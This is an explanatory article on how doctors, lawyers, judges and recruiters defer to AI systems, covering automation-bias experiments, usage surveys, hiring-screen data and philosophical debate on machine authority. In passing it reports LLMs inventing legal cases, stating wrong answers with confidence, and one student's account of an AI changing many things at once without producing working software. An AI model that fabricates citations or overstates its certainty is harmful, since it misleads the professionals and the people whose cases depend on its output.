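# Deference to AI systems in healthcare, law and hiring

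## What does it mean to defer to an AI system?

Deferring to an AI system means adopting its answer because the system gave it, rather than because one has checked the reasons behind it. Doctors, lawyers, judges and recruiters now often have the opportunity to do this. Some use software that scores scans or job applications. Others use large language models (LLMs), AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude that learn from text and answer in ordinary language. The answer usually concerns a particular person, who may never find out that software played a part in the decision.

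A doctor opens a chest scan and finds a suggested diagnosis of pneumonia already beside the image. A judge's clerk gives him a draft order, written by an LLM, that denies a motion and cites six cases. A recruiter scrolls down a list of applicants and reaches a name labeled "do not recommend".

A professional can agree with an AI system without deferring to it. If the software reports pneumonia and the doctor agrees, she may have studied the scan, seen the shadow on the lung and reached the same conclusion herself. Or she may have deferred, entering "pneumonia" because the screen showed it. The patient's record is the same either way, so a high rate of agreement between professionals and software is weak evidence of deference. To measure deference, a researcher has to know what the professional would have concluded alone.

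### The vocabulary

Deference makes most sense towards an epistemic authority, a source so much better placed than you to know about a subject that its word gives you strong reason to believe it. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, the philosopher Lange (2025) uses a longer definition by Christoph Jäger. It says that a source is an authority for a person in a particular domain, at a given time and relative to a goal such as gaining true beliefs, if three conditions hold: the source is in a substantially better position than the person to know about the domain; it is therefore able, and also prepared, to help the person reach the goal; and the person correctly believes this.

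Authority in this sense is always relative to somebody. A program that reads chest scans better than a family doctor may be an authority for her and not for the radiologist down the corridor. It has no standing on whether this patient will tolerate the drug. Lange contrasts this with expertise, which he treats as an absolute threshold: an expert has to know more than most of the community, while an authority only has to know much more than you. The belief condition matters too. A program that the doctor wrongly thinks excellent is no authority for her, however often she obeys it. (Whether software can be "prepared" to help anyone is something philosophers dispute.)

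Reliance requires less than authority does. To rely on an output is to act on it expecting it to be correct, without assuming anything about the source's goodwill or responsibility. The judge relies on his citation software the way he relies on a calculator. To trust someone is to rely on them and also hold them answerable, so that a failure counts as a betrayal and not only as a malfunction. If the clerk slips an invented case into the draft, the judge can feel let down and demand an explanation from her. People who say they "trust" a diagnostic program often mean only that they rely on it, and surveys seldom separate the two.

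Over-reliance means following a wrong output when one's own judgement or an available check would have done better. Under-reliance means rejecting a correct output in favour of one's own worse judgement. Lange treats the two as twin hazards, blind deference and irrational scepticism. Both definitions depend on a comparison that is easy to overlook, between the output and the person's alternatives. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis has not over-relied if no colleague or available test would have corrected it.

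Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. The term describes how a person reaches a decision, whether or not the decision is right. A recruiter who never opens applications that a screening system labels "do not recommend" shows this bias even when every label is right.

### Who decides, and whose answer stands

The law or an employer's rules determine who has formal authority over a case. For example, a doctor makes the diagnosis, a judge rules on the motion, and a hiring manager chooses whom to interview. De facto authority belongs to the person or system whose answer stands in practice, and it can shift without any change in the formal rules. A judge who signs every draft order without reading it keeps all of his legal power, but the content of his rulings comes from whoever or whatever drafted them.

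An automated verdict is an AI output that in practice decides a person's case, whether or not a human formally signs it. All three situations formally have human oversight, meaning that a person reviews the output and can change or reject it before it takes effect. The output becomes a verdict when nobody departs from it, even if nobody intended this. For example, an employer may buy a tool to rank a long list of applicants, and reviewers start at the top and fill the interview slots before they reach the bottom.

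The clearest large example comes from hiring. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the records of pymetrics, a vendor whose software assesses applicants through online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and appetite for risk. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. A model gave each application a score between 0 and 1. Applications scoring above 0.5 were labelled "recommend" and those scoring below it "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications received the "do not recommend" label. The label was formally advice, and the employer made the decision.

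The average position drew 2,404 applications, which would take one person about 80 hours to read at two minutes each. Bommasani and colleagues therefore treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection. They infer this from the volume and from earlier research, since they analyse the vendor's recommendations rather than the employers' final choices, and some clients received finer gradings than a two-way label. However, they also cite a finding that where applications are fewer, people whom an algorithm ranks in the bottom half still reach the shortlist between 18% and 31% of the time. The same kind of label can therefore work as advice when there are few applicants and as a rejection when there are many. Its effect probably depends more on the number of applications per reviewer than on its wording.

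A low rate of departures from a system's outputs does not prove over-reliance. If a system gives the right yes-or-no answer in 90 cases out of 100, a reviewer who accepts every output gets 90 right. A reviewer who overturns ten outputs at random will, on average, change nine correct answers to wrong ones and correct one error, leaving 82 right, which is worse than no review. A reviewer who overturns exactly the ten errors gets all 100 right. The last two reviewers depart from the system equally often, so telling them apart requires knowing which outputs were wrong.

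### When an error comes to light

An output's ground truth is the independently established fact against which it can be judged right or wrong. Healthcare, law and hiring differ greatly in how much ground truth they have, and so in how much people can learn from experience about whether to defer.

Mistakes are easier to discover in medicine than in law or hiring. If a patient with suspected pneumonia has something else, a laboratory culture, a second scan or the failure of the antibiotics may reveal it within days. A biopsy can show whether a growth is cancer. But doctors order biopsies when something looks suspicious, so they discover false alarms quickly, while a tumour that both the software and the doctor missed may not be found until it causes symptoms, perhaps at another hospital. For some conditions, the best available standard is the opinion of a panel of specialists, so a "correct"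 diagnosis is only one that the panel agreed with.

In law, some parts of a draft order are easier to check than others. Anyone with a case database can find out in minutes whether a cited case exists. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, a survey of a random sample of US federal judges, quote one judge whose law clerk had finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write its own on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases in the AI version were fake. Fake cases are a form of hallucination, which is fluent AI text that states something false or made up. They are the easiest legal error to catch, whereas finding a wrong summary of what a real case decided requires reading the case. Jaitley and colleagues point out that specialised legal tools, which have access to real case databases, can reduce the risk of fake citations,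 but that other errors, such as wrong summaries, are harder to remove.

Even if the citations in an LLM's draft can be checked, there may be no fact yet against which to check its answer to the legal question. For example, competent lawyers can argue either side of whether a statute written for telephone calls covers a chatbot, until a court with the power to settle the matter does so. Until then, an LLM's confident answer is neither right nor wrong in the way a diagnosis is. If a judge signs an order that an LLM drafted, the order binds the parties unless one of them appeals successfully, and other lawyers may cite it. An AI output can therefore help create the standard by which people later judge AI outputs, which doesn't happen when an AI system diagnoses pneumonia.

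Hiring has the worst feedback of the three fields. An employer sees how well the people it hired perform, but never sees how the people it rejected would have performed. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are known only for cases decided one way. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the employer follows the software's recommendations and hires 100, and 80 of them do well. The employer knows that 80% of its hires were good, but its records would be the same whether 50 or 700 of the 900 rejected applicants would have done well. To estimate that number, it would have to hire some people the software recommended rejecting and track their performance, which costs money and which few managers would volunteer to do.

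Training can build the same blind spot into the software. For each position, pymetrics used at least 50 current employees as examples of what to look for and compared them with random profiles from its own database, not with people who had done the job badly. The model therefore learns to distinguish an employer's current staff from other people who played its games, which may or may not be the same as distinguishing good workers from bad ones. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the scores predicted performance.

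Because the software gives the same output for the same input, the researchers could run applicants through models for positions they had never applied to. Every applicant would have earned a "recommend" from at least one model. This method reveals the label a person would have received elsewhere, but not the work she would have done. Researchers can also compare groups. US guidelines on employment discrimination direct scrutiny to a job where one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the most-selected group's and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions combined, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of White applications, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the test. But 10.6% of individual positions failed it for Black applicants. Such a disparity is a reason to investigate a model, but it does not show that the label was wrong for any particular rejected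 applicant.

### How many professionals use AI systems

No major survey yet measures how often professionals follow an AI output. The surveys measure use, so a physician who rejects every suggestion counts as a user just like one who accepts them all. The surveys also define use in very different ways.

The best recent source on doctors is the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). For lawyers, the most useful figure from an organization that does not sell legal software is in the State Bar of Texas's *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026). *The State of AI in HR 2026*, from SHRM, a professional association for human-resources (HR) staff, covers employers. The figures for judges come from Jaitley's survey.

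| Who answered | What counted as use | Share | Use closest to deciding a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,342 US physicians, January–February 2026 | At least one of 17 listed applications in their practice | 72% | Assistive diagnosis, 17% |
| Texas attorneys, 2026 | AI use, as attorneys reported it | 62% | Legal research, 53% |
| 112 US federal judges, December 2025 | Any of 12 listed tools, even "rarely" | 62% | Informing decisions, 4.5%; making decisions, 1.8% |
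| HR professionals, December 2025 | AI in the organisation's HR function | 39% | Recruiting of any kind, 27% |

The figure for physicians is often quoted as a higher number. The American Medical Association's press release *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) puts the share of physicians who use AI at 81%. The survey's chart labels that number "awareness or use", and it includes the 9% who were unsure which AI applications their practice offered. Most of the use is for clerical work or consulting medical literature. Summarizing medical research and standards of care is the most common use, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024, while assistive diagnosis rose from 12% to 17%. Doctors who use AI to help with diagnosis are still a minority, but a doctor who takes the standard of care from an AI summary may be deferring just as much.

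Lawyers have adopted AI faster. The share of Texas attorneys using it rose from 30% in 2024 to 62%. Among users, 63% named ChatGPT and 30% named Westlaw/CoCounsel, the most common specialised legal product. The American Bar Association's national survey for 2024 also found 30% of lawyers using AI, according to the ABA Journal, with 46% at firms of 100 or more lawyers and 18% among solo practitioners. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) reports a higher figure, from just over 700 respondents, but Bloomberg Law sells legal research tools, so the Texas figure is safer to rely on.

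The figures for judges rest on few people and depend on how the questions were worded. Jaitley and colleagues approached 502 judges and 112 replied, so the 1.8% who make decisions with AI are two people. Only 22.4% used a tool weekly or daily. When asked later what they used AI for, 51% answered that they did not use it in their work, but fifteen of those judges had just reported using one of the listed tools. The survey probably also undercounts cases like the example above, in which the judge got his draft from a clerk. Judges reported more legal research with AI by others in their chambers (39.8%) than by themselves (30.0%), and some wrote that they did not know what their staff used.

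Published estimates of how many employers use AI in hiring conflict. Bommasani and colleagues write, citing earlier work, that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. Their plain-language summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), calls these algorithms "AI screening tools". SHRM's figure of 27% covers any use of AI in recruiting, which according to its *AI HR 2026 from hype to measured human centered impact* includes writing job advertisements and scheduling interviews, so the share that screens people with AI should be lower. Part of the gap may come from differing definitions, since a recruiter may not think of an old keyword filter as AI. SHRM's sample is also an unweighted panel, and its report gives the size as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. Neither percentage is a good guide to how many applicants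 are affected. 60% of organisations with at least 5,000 employees use AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100, and a single vacancy at a large employer can put thousands of people through the same model.

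## Why do people accept an AI system's answer over their own?

A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from software may never have looked at the scan, or she may have looked, seen something else and decided that the software was more likely to be right. A fix for one of these failures may not help with the other. Alberdi et al. (2009) reviewed the research on automation bias and warned that the term "over-reliance" obscures the differences between several mechanisms. The usual responses, training and new procedures, don't address all of them.

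Psychologists have studied some of these mechanisms in experiments, mostly with students and online volunteers. Workplaces add pressures that few experiments reproduce.

### Checking less

The classic experiment, published by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999, comes from aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the method in detail. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges that sometimes moved into a red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and other instruments were always right.

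The aid failed on 12 of 100 events. It gave no prompt on six of them, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, or 41%, while students without an aid missed 3%. Failing to act because the system gave no prompt is an error of omission. On the other six events, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed the recommendation 65% of the time. Following a wrong prompt is an error of commission. Only one student made no errors of commission, and 23% followed all six wrong prompts.

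However, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and lost about 6 on the other 12. An employer who looked only at the total would be right to keep the aid, but wouldn't see how badly people did when it failed.

The aid announced 94% of events, but the students estimated 81%, so overrating it doesn't explain why they followed it. People can have a fairly low opinion of a system and still stop watching the instruments, so surveys that ask professionals whether they trust AI may be a poor measure of whether they check it.

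Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) lists the explanations that Skitka and her co-authors favoured. People avoid mental effort where they can. They work less hard in a group, and may treat the computer as a group member who shares the responsibility. They also tend to conform to authority figures, which a computer can resemble. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

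In their 2010 review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that people neglect an automated task mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, that experts do so as well as novices, and that practice doesn't prevent it. Skitka's experiment fits this account because its joystick task needed constant attention. But the students with the aid tracked the target no better than those without it and found the work just as hard, so it is unclear how they used the attention it saved them.

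Professional pilots made similar errors in a flight simulator. According to Aviation Today, the experimenters reminded them that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire, then showed them a false fire message. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, though they wrote on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers also tested pilots in simulated flights and found that the pilots tended to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared. A professional who sincerely says they checked an output may therefore be mistaken.

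### Cognitive surrender

Skitka's students stopped monitoring instruments, and someone who gives a problem to a chatbot can skip the reasoning as well. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call it "cognitive surrender" when a person adopts an AI answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a limited task, such as arithmetic to a calculator, but keeps control of the reasoning.

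Three experiments with 1,372 participants used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, an LLM from OpenAI, in a chat window. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

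In the first experiment, people without access to an AI chat solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access solved 71.0% when the AI's answers were correct and 31.5% when they were wrong. They opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct answers 92.7% of the time and wrong ones 79.8%. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

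The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reported that people accept wrong AI answers 80% of the time, but that figure covers only the puzzles on which participants chose to consult the AI. They consulted it on 52.8% of the puzzles for which it would have given a wrong answer and followed it on 79.8% of those, or about 42% overall. Even this overstates the AI's influence, because the wrong answer was the tempting one and people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong. A better measure of the harm is the fall in accuracy from 45.8% for people working alone to 31.5% when the available AI would give a wrong answer, about 14 percentage points. If the AI made no difference when participants didn't consult it, accuracy fell by about 27 points when they did.

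The term "surrender" is stronger than the evidence supports, because the experiments recorded only participants' answers. A participant who studied the AI's explanation and found it convincing counts the same as one who copied the answer without reading the explanation. Differences between participants give some support to the idea that effort matters. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, had about 77% lower odds of following a wrong answer after consulting the AI, while those who scored one standard deviation higher on trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy.

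Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less likely to admit that they don't know an answer. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers picked questions that their LLM almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while those who could ask the AI declined 6% of the time. In a later experiment, access to the AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

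Some participants in that later experiment gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so they could expect to gain by answering only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. Those who could ask the AI still declined only 2% of the time, and their average confidence was 73.5. If that number is read as a percentage chance of being right, it made sense for them to answer, and their mistake was being too confident. The AI's answers seem to have changed what people thought they knew, and a small fine for errors does little to correct that. The experiments don't show how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the questions to make the AI fail. Newer models often answered all but the hardest question correctly.

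Relying on AI may also make people more dependent on it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students' maths practice, reports that generative AI reduced the knowledge students retained, which earlier tools such as calculators had not done. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students describe handing over the parts of a project they understood least, finding that they could not judge the result, and then asking the AI for more help. One recalled that the AI "started changing a ton of things at once" and never produced working software. These personal accounts can't show how common the pattern is, but they suggest how people might lose both the habit of checking an AI's work and the ability to do it.

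### Fluent answers and visible reasoning

Participants in these experiments read fluent text, and Shaw and Nave's AI also explained its answers. Neither team varied the style of the answers, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the writing and how much from simply being given an answer.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that visible reasoning encourages deference. Many recent LLMs generate intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. This text tends to make answers more accurate, but it does not always reflect how the model produced them. Users often see only a summary of it or a status label such as "analysing".

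A chain of thought may describe making an assumption, reconsidering the evidence and revising the conclusion. This resembles a person thinking, so users come to see the system as something that could exercise judgement on their behalf. Lack and colleagues think a user must also believe that the system knows more than she does, since the ability to think isn't reason enough to ask someone to calculate a drug dose. They trace that belief to machines' reputation for precision and to decades of claims that AI outperforms experts.

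The argument is plausible, but Lack and colleagues did not test it in an experiment, and they say that a chain of thought does not necessarily increase deference. In the closest experiment they cite, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that people trusted LLM answers more when the answers came with citations, even random ones. But that finding is about trust, which can differ from deference, as when Skitka's students followed an aid even though they underrated it.

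Lack and colleagues found no evidence that explanations lead people to reject wrong outputs, although visible reasoning could in principle help users catch a false step. In trials with doctors, explanations have changed how much weight the doctors gave the advice without reliably improving their ability to tell good advice from bad. In one study where the explanation contradicted known medical facts, some participants responded that "the model must know something I don't".

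### Appreciation and aversion

Ten years ago, psychologists worried more about people ignoring algorithms than deferring to them. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for example of how well business students would do. Participants who had first watched the model make forecasts, including some bad ones, were less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it outperform the human forecaster.

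Logg, Minson and Moore reported a seemingly opposite result in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). People gave the same number more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. Participants estimated a quantity, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their estimate. The researchers measured the influence of the advice by dividing the change in each person's estimate by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. For example, someone who guesses 70 kg, hears 80 kg and settles on 75 kg has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

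The main difference between the two studies is that Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes and Logg's had not. Logg and colleagues also found that people's preference for algorithms was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate rather than another person's. It was weaker among professional forecasters too, who were less accurate because they discounted the algorithm's advice. So people seem to trust an algorithm until they see it make a mistake, or unless they are very confident in their own judgement.

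Both papers predate conversational AI, and Shaw and Nave's third experiment suggests that people can see an AI make mistakes without becoming generally averse to its advice. They paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. With payment and feedback, participants who consulted the AI rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% without them. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, 92.2% of the time compared with 87.6%. One possible reason is that people can check the answer to a puzzle by working it out, but can't check a forecast in advance. Because the experiment combined payment with feedback, it can't show which of them helped.

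If people turn against a system because they see its mistakes, they should do so less often in hiring than in medicine, since recruiters almost never find out that the software wrongly rejected someone.

### How to measure reliance

Shaw and Nave's follow rates don't show what participants would have answered alone. Researchers can find this out by recording a person's answer before and after she sees the AI's output. They can then calculate how often she switched to the AI's answer when she was initially wrong and the AI was right, where a low share indicates under-reliance. They can also calculate how often she kept her own answer when she was initially right and the AI was wrong, where a low share indicates over-reliance.

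Suppose two doctors each judge whether 200 patients have pneumonia, before and after seeing a program's answer. Each is right in 150 cases at first, and the program is right in 170.

| First answers | Cases | Dr Adams finally right | Dr Brown finally right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor and program both right | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| Doctor wrong, program right | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Doctor right, program wrong | 20 | 8 | 18 |
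| Doctor and program both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 168 | 188 |

Dr Adams switches to the program's answer in 30 of the 40 cases where she should (75%) and holds to her own in 8 of the 20 where she should (40%). Dr Brown switches in all 40 and holds in 18 of the 20 (90%). Both doctors' final answers agree with the program's in 182 of 200 cases, so a hospital that tracked only agreement could not tell them apart. But Dr Brown gets 18 more cases right than the program, while Dr Adams gets two fewer right than if she had copied it.

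These measures are less precise when the program is accurate, because it makes fewer errors to test people on. With only 20 such cases, Dr Adams's true rate of keeping her own answer could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. Writing down an answer first may also make a doctor more attached to it, so the test may understate how much she defers on an ordinary day, when the program's answer is already on the screen.

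### The arithmetic of vigilance

Even a conscientious reviewer has less to gain from checking as a system improves. Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes and catches any error. If 1 output in 20 is wrong, she catches one error for every 200 minutes of checking, on average. If 1 in 500 is wrong, each catch takes 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours. A reviewer who spots only half of the errors needs twice as long per catch.

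If a reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, catching one error costs $200 with the less accurate system and $5,000 with the more accurate one. Spending $5,000 is worthwhile to catch a missed cancer but not a misspelled address, so whether to check depends on the stakes as well as the error rate.

Reviewers learn less from experience when an AI system rarely makes mistakes. If the system errs once in 500 cases, a reviewer who checks 100 outputs has an 82% chance of finding no errors. At an error rate of 1 in 20, that chance is below 1%. A reviewer who finds no errors in the more accurate system's outputs could reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time, and she would have no way to tell from her own experience whether the system ever errs.

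The more accurate system can still leave fewer errors, even if nobody reviews its answers. Over 10,000 cases it makes 20 errors, while the less accurate one makes 500. If reviewers caught 90% of those 500, 50 would remain. But the 20 errors would reach people whose cases nobody had examined, and the reviewer who saves ten minutes by not checking is rarely the person harmed by a mistake.

### Pressures at work

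The most obvious pressure to accept an AI system's answer is lack of time. A recruiter with thousands of applications can't read them all carefully. But in a laboratory study by Shaw and Nave, a time limit did not make people consult AI more. Participants given only 30 seconds per puzzle opened the chat on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% for participants without a limit, perhaps because using the chat also takes time. At work, the AI's output is often already on the screen and checking it takes time, so a deadline probably pushes people towards accepting it.

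Defaults matter because many AI systems show an answer before anyone asks for one. In their last experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues displayed the AI's advice automatically. Without payment for accuracy, participants declined to answer only 1% of the time, compared with 35% when they had no AI. The figure was 2% in an almost identical experiment where participants had to request the advice, so the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to consult the AI. Automatic display may also have reduced accuracy. Participants got 7% of questions right when the advice appeared automatically and 11% when they had to ask for it, though these figures come from separate experiments.

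Employers can also make disagreeing with an AI system more work than agreeing with it. For example, an insurance reviewer might be able to accept the software's recommendation with one click, but have to write a five-minute justification to override it. If she disagrees with six of the 40 recommendations she reviews in a day, overriding them adds half an hour to her work. The rule has a legitimate purpose, since it discourages careless overrides, but it also discourages correct ones.

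Fear of blame can also lead a professional to accept an AI system's answer over her own. If she overrides the system and is wrong, the decision is hers alone, but if she follows it and it is wrong, she can point to the software her employer chose. Suppose a mistaken override brings three times as much blame as a mistaken acceptance, and she is 60% sure the system is wrong. Her expected blame is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 if she overrides it and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 if she follows it. To minimise blame, she should override only when she is more than 75% sure. When she is between 50% and 75% sure, this gives her a reason to approve an answer she believes is probably wrong, even if she is paying attention and doesn't trust the system too much.

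The three-to-one ratio is invented, and in some jobs people may be blamed more for following a bad output than for overriding a good one. Making people answerable for their results does not reliably solve the problem either. Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on some of the pilots in their study and found no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not anyone had imposed it, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, however, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place.

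## Can an AI system be an authority, or is it only an instrument?

A doctor who blames the software for a wrong diagnosis treats it like a colleague who gave her bad advice. She wouldn't treat a thermometer that way, though she also acts on its readings. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system is more like the colleague or the thermometer. The answer affects how users should check its output and whom they can hold responsible when it is wrong.

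### What makes a source an authority

On the traditional view, an epistemic authority is a person who knows or understands much more about a subject than you do and can tell you some of it. That seems to exclude software, because knowing something involves believing it, and on most accounts current AI systems don't believe anything. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026), a master's thesis on applying theories of human testimony to AI, adds that philosophers usually describe deference as yielding to someone's belief or opinion. On that description, a system without beliefs would offer nothing to defer to.

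Alvin Goldman's influential 2001 account of expertise also started from beliefs. He wrote that an expert has more true beliefs about a subject than most people do, and the skill to answer new questions about it. But in *Epistemic Authority*, a survey of the debate, Jäger (2022) links Goldman's later work to the idea that an expert is someone laypeople can ask for accurate answers. Philosophers call accounts like this functional, because these accounts define an authority by what it does for the people who consult it.

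Jäger's definition, which Lange uses, is functional too. It requires a source to be in a "substantially" better position than you, which excludes near-equals. If one person is right 80% of the time and another 78%, Jäger would not normally call the first an authority for the second. The gap can also be too wide, since an expert who relies on technical vocabulary may be unable to help a beginner.

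The definition applies to a particular time, because a source can deteriorate. If a doctor who has always given sound advice tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, the patient should stop treating the doctor as an authority. A program can change just as abruptly when its vendor updates it. The definition also requires the source's help to come from its superior position. A tutor who knows no more than her pupil may help him by asking good questions, but that doesn't make her an authority on the subject.

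For Jäger, a source is an authority for a user only if the user correctly believes that it is superior. Jäger points out that this kind of authority does not automatically pass along a chain. Suppose a radiologist correctly believes that a program is far better than she is at finding small tumours, and her patient correctly believes that she is far better at it than he is. The program may be an authority for the radiologist, and she may be one for the patient. But the program is not an authority for the patient if he has never heard of it, even if his treatment depends on its answer.

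The definition requires an authority to be "prepared" to help. If that means willing, software fails the test, but if it means set up to answer when someone asks, most AI systems pass. Jäger accepts that people speak of instruments and theories as having authority, but he considers the authority of persons more fundamental because people produce the instruments and theories. He also thinks that helping a layperson takes intellectual virtues as well as competence.

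According to Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, the philosopher Rico Hauswald sees three options: deny that LLMs can be authorities, accept that they have mental states such as beliefs, or revise the traditional view of authority. He chooses the third. On his account, a user defers to an LLM by treating its outputs as signs of the truth that are strong enough to justify believing what they indicate. The outputs have to be reliably related to the truth, but the LLM doesn't have to believe them. In *Epistemic Deference*, Hauswald argues that a layperson who defers still has work to do and should keep a critical stance.

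Bell objects that this definition makes a tree's rings an authority on the tree's age. A defender of Hauswald could accept that result, or could add that an authority must answer questions across a whole subject, which an LLM does and a tree doesn't. The second reply is sensible, but it is hard to say what would make it correct. Bell suspects there may be no fact about what an epistemic authority is, only various possible definitions. If so, the objections to machine authority matter mainly for the risks they identify, whether or not we call the machine an authority.

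### Intellectual virtues

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, reject some philosophers' argument that people ought to follow an AI system if it is accurate enough. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge and expertise through the qualities of the person who has them, such as care and honesty. An expert radiologist gives right answers, but she also notices when a scan looks strange, orders another one and admits when a case is beyond her. Software has no character of this kind, so in their view it cannot be an expert. However, they think AI can hold "weak authority" in certain contexts, according to *New Publication*, an announcement of the paper by IBME, a bioethics institute at the University of Zurich.

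A functionalist can reply that a patient needs the strange scan to be noticed, whoever or whatever notices it. Bioethics Today's *Computer Says* similarly suggests asking whether designers can make a medical AI system behave consistently with virtues, rather than whether the system has them. A system that regularly avoids claiming more than it can support would be humble in a derivative sense.

This reply works if the behaviour continues in unfamiliar cases, where virtues are most useful. A careful doctor can be careful about a disease she has never seen, but a program may flag only the kinds of uncertainty its developers tested. The LLM in Marcoccia's film experiments did not behave humbly, since it gave wrong answers where many people working alone admitted they didn't know. Another system might do better, so the objection is a reason to test each system on unfamiliar cases rather than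 to rule out all systems.

Ferrario and colleagues also propose that a person who successfully makes an AI system part of her own work forms a "hybrid" agent with it. They think this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority, and that it is the right thing for people to trust. This fits how patients usually encounter medical AI, which is through a doctor who uses it.

The difficulty is in the word "successfully". Of the two imaginary doctors who used the same pneumonia program, Dr Brown did better with it than the program did alone, so Dr Brown and the program together deserve more deference than either does separately. Dr Adams's patients would have done slightly better with the program alone. A patient who meets one of these doctors can't tell whether the doctor and the program together do better or worse than the program alone.

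### "Bullshit machines"

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who have to keep track of the truth to hide it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. Several philosophers have applied the term "bullshit" to LLMs, because an LLM can produce a plausible sentence whether or not it is true. *Learning from AI's Bullshit* (Landes, 2025) contrasts this term with "hallucinations", the word technology companies prefer.

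Mizrahi uses this idea to argue against machine authority. If LLMs are bullshit machines, he reasons, their outputs cannot be reliable signs of the truth, so LLMs do not deserve the epistemic respect that people owe to authorities. Hauswald replied in "Why Shouldn't There be Reliable 'Bullshit Machines'?", published in the online journal Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective.

Hauswald's question is a good one, because a thermometer has no concern for truth either and is usually right. Indifference to truth makes a person unreliable because he has other goals, such as impressing his listeners, and will say false things to achieve them. To show that an LLM is also unreliable, Mizrahi needs evidence that the way it was built makes it wrong too often. In *Output first*, a talk on the dispute, Wyatt proposes judging LLMs directly by the quality of their outputs. Whether an LLM produces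 bullshit would then depend on its record, and the answer could differ between LLMs or between subjects.

The objection does identify a real difference between LLMs and thermometers, which is that an LLM's errors can be harder to notice. A broken thermometer often shows an absurd number, and a nurse who reads 20°C on a living patient knows to try another. An LLM can state a false claim as fluently as a true one. A lawyer has to look up a fake case to discover that it is fake, and she might not if she is in a hurry. So an LLM could be right more often than a thermometer and still be harder to use safely.

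The argument also has little force against AI systems that don't produce prose. Developers can train a scan-reading program on images labelled with biopsy results and adjust it until its answers match those results. The pymetrics hiring models, however, may be very reliable at recognising people who resemble an employer's current staff without being reliable at identifying who would do the job well. Anyone who calls a system reliable therefore has to say what it is reliable at.

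### Correlations and causes

Some philosophers of medicine have a different reason for treating AI as a tool. They argue that medicine seeks causes supported by evidence, while AI systems find statistical correlations, however accurate. They think medical AI should remain under the authority of medical practice, like the other instruments doctors use, until medical practice finds a way to handle this difference.

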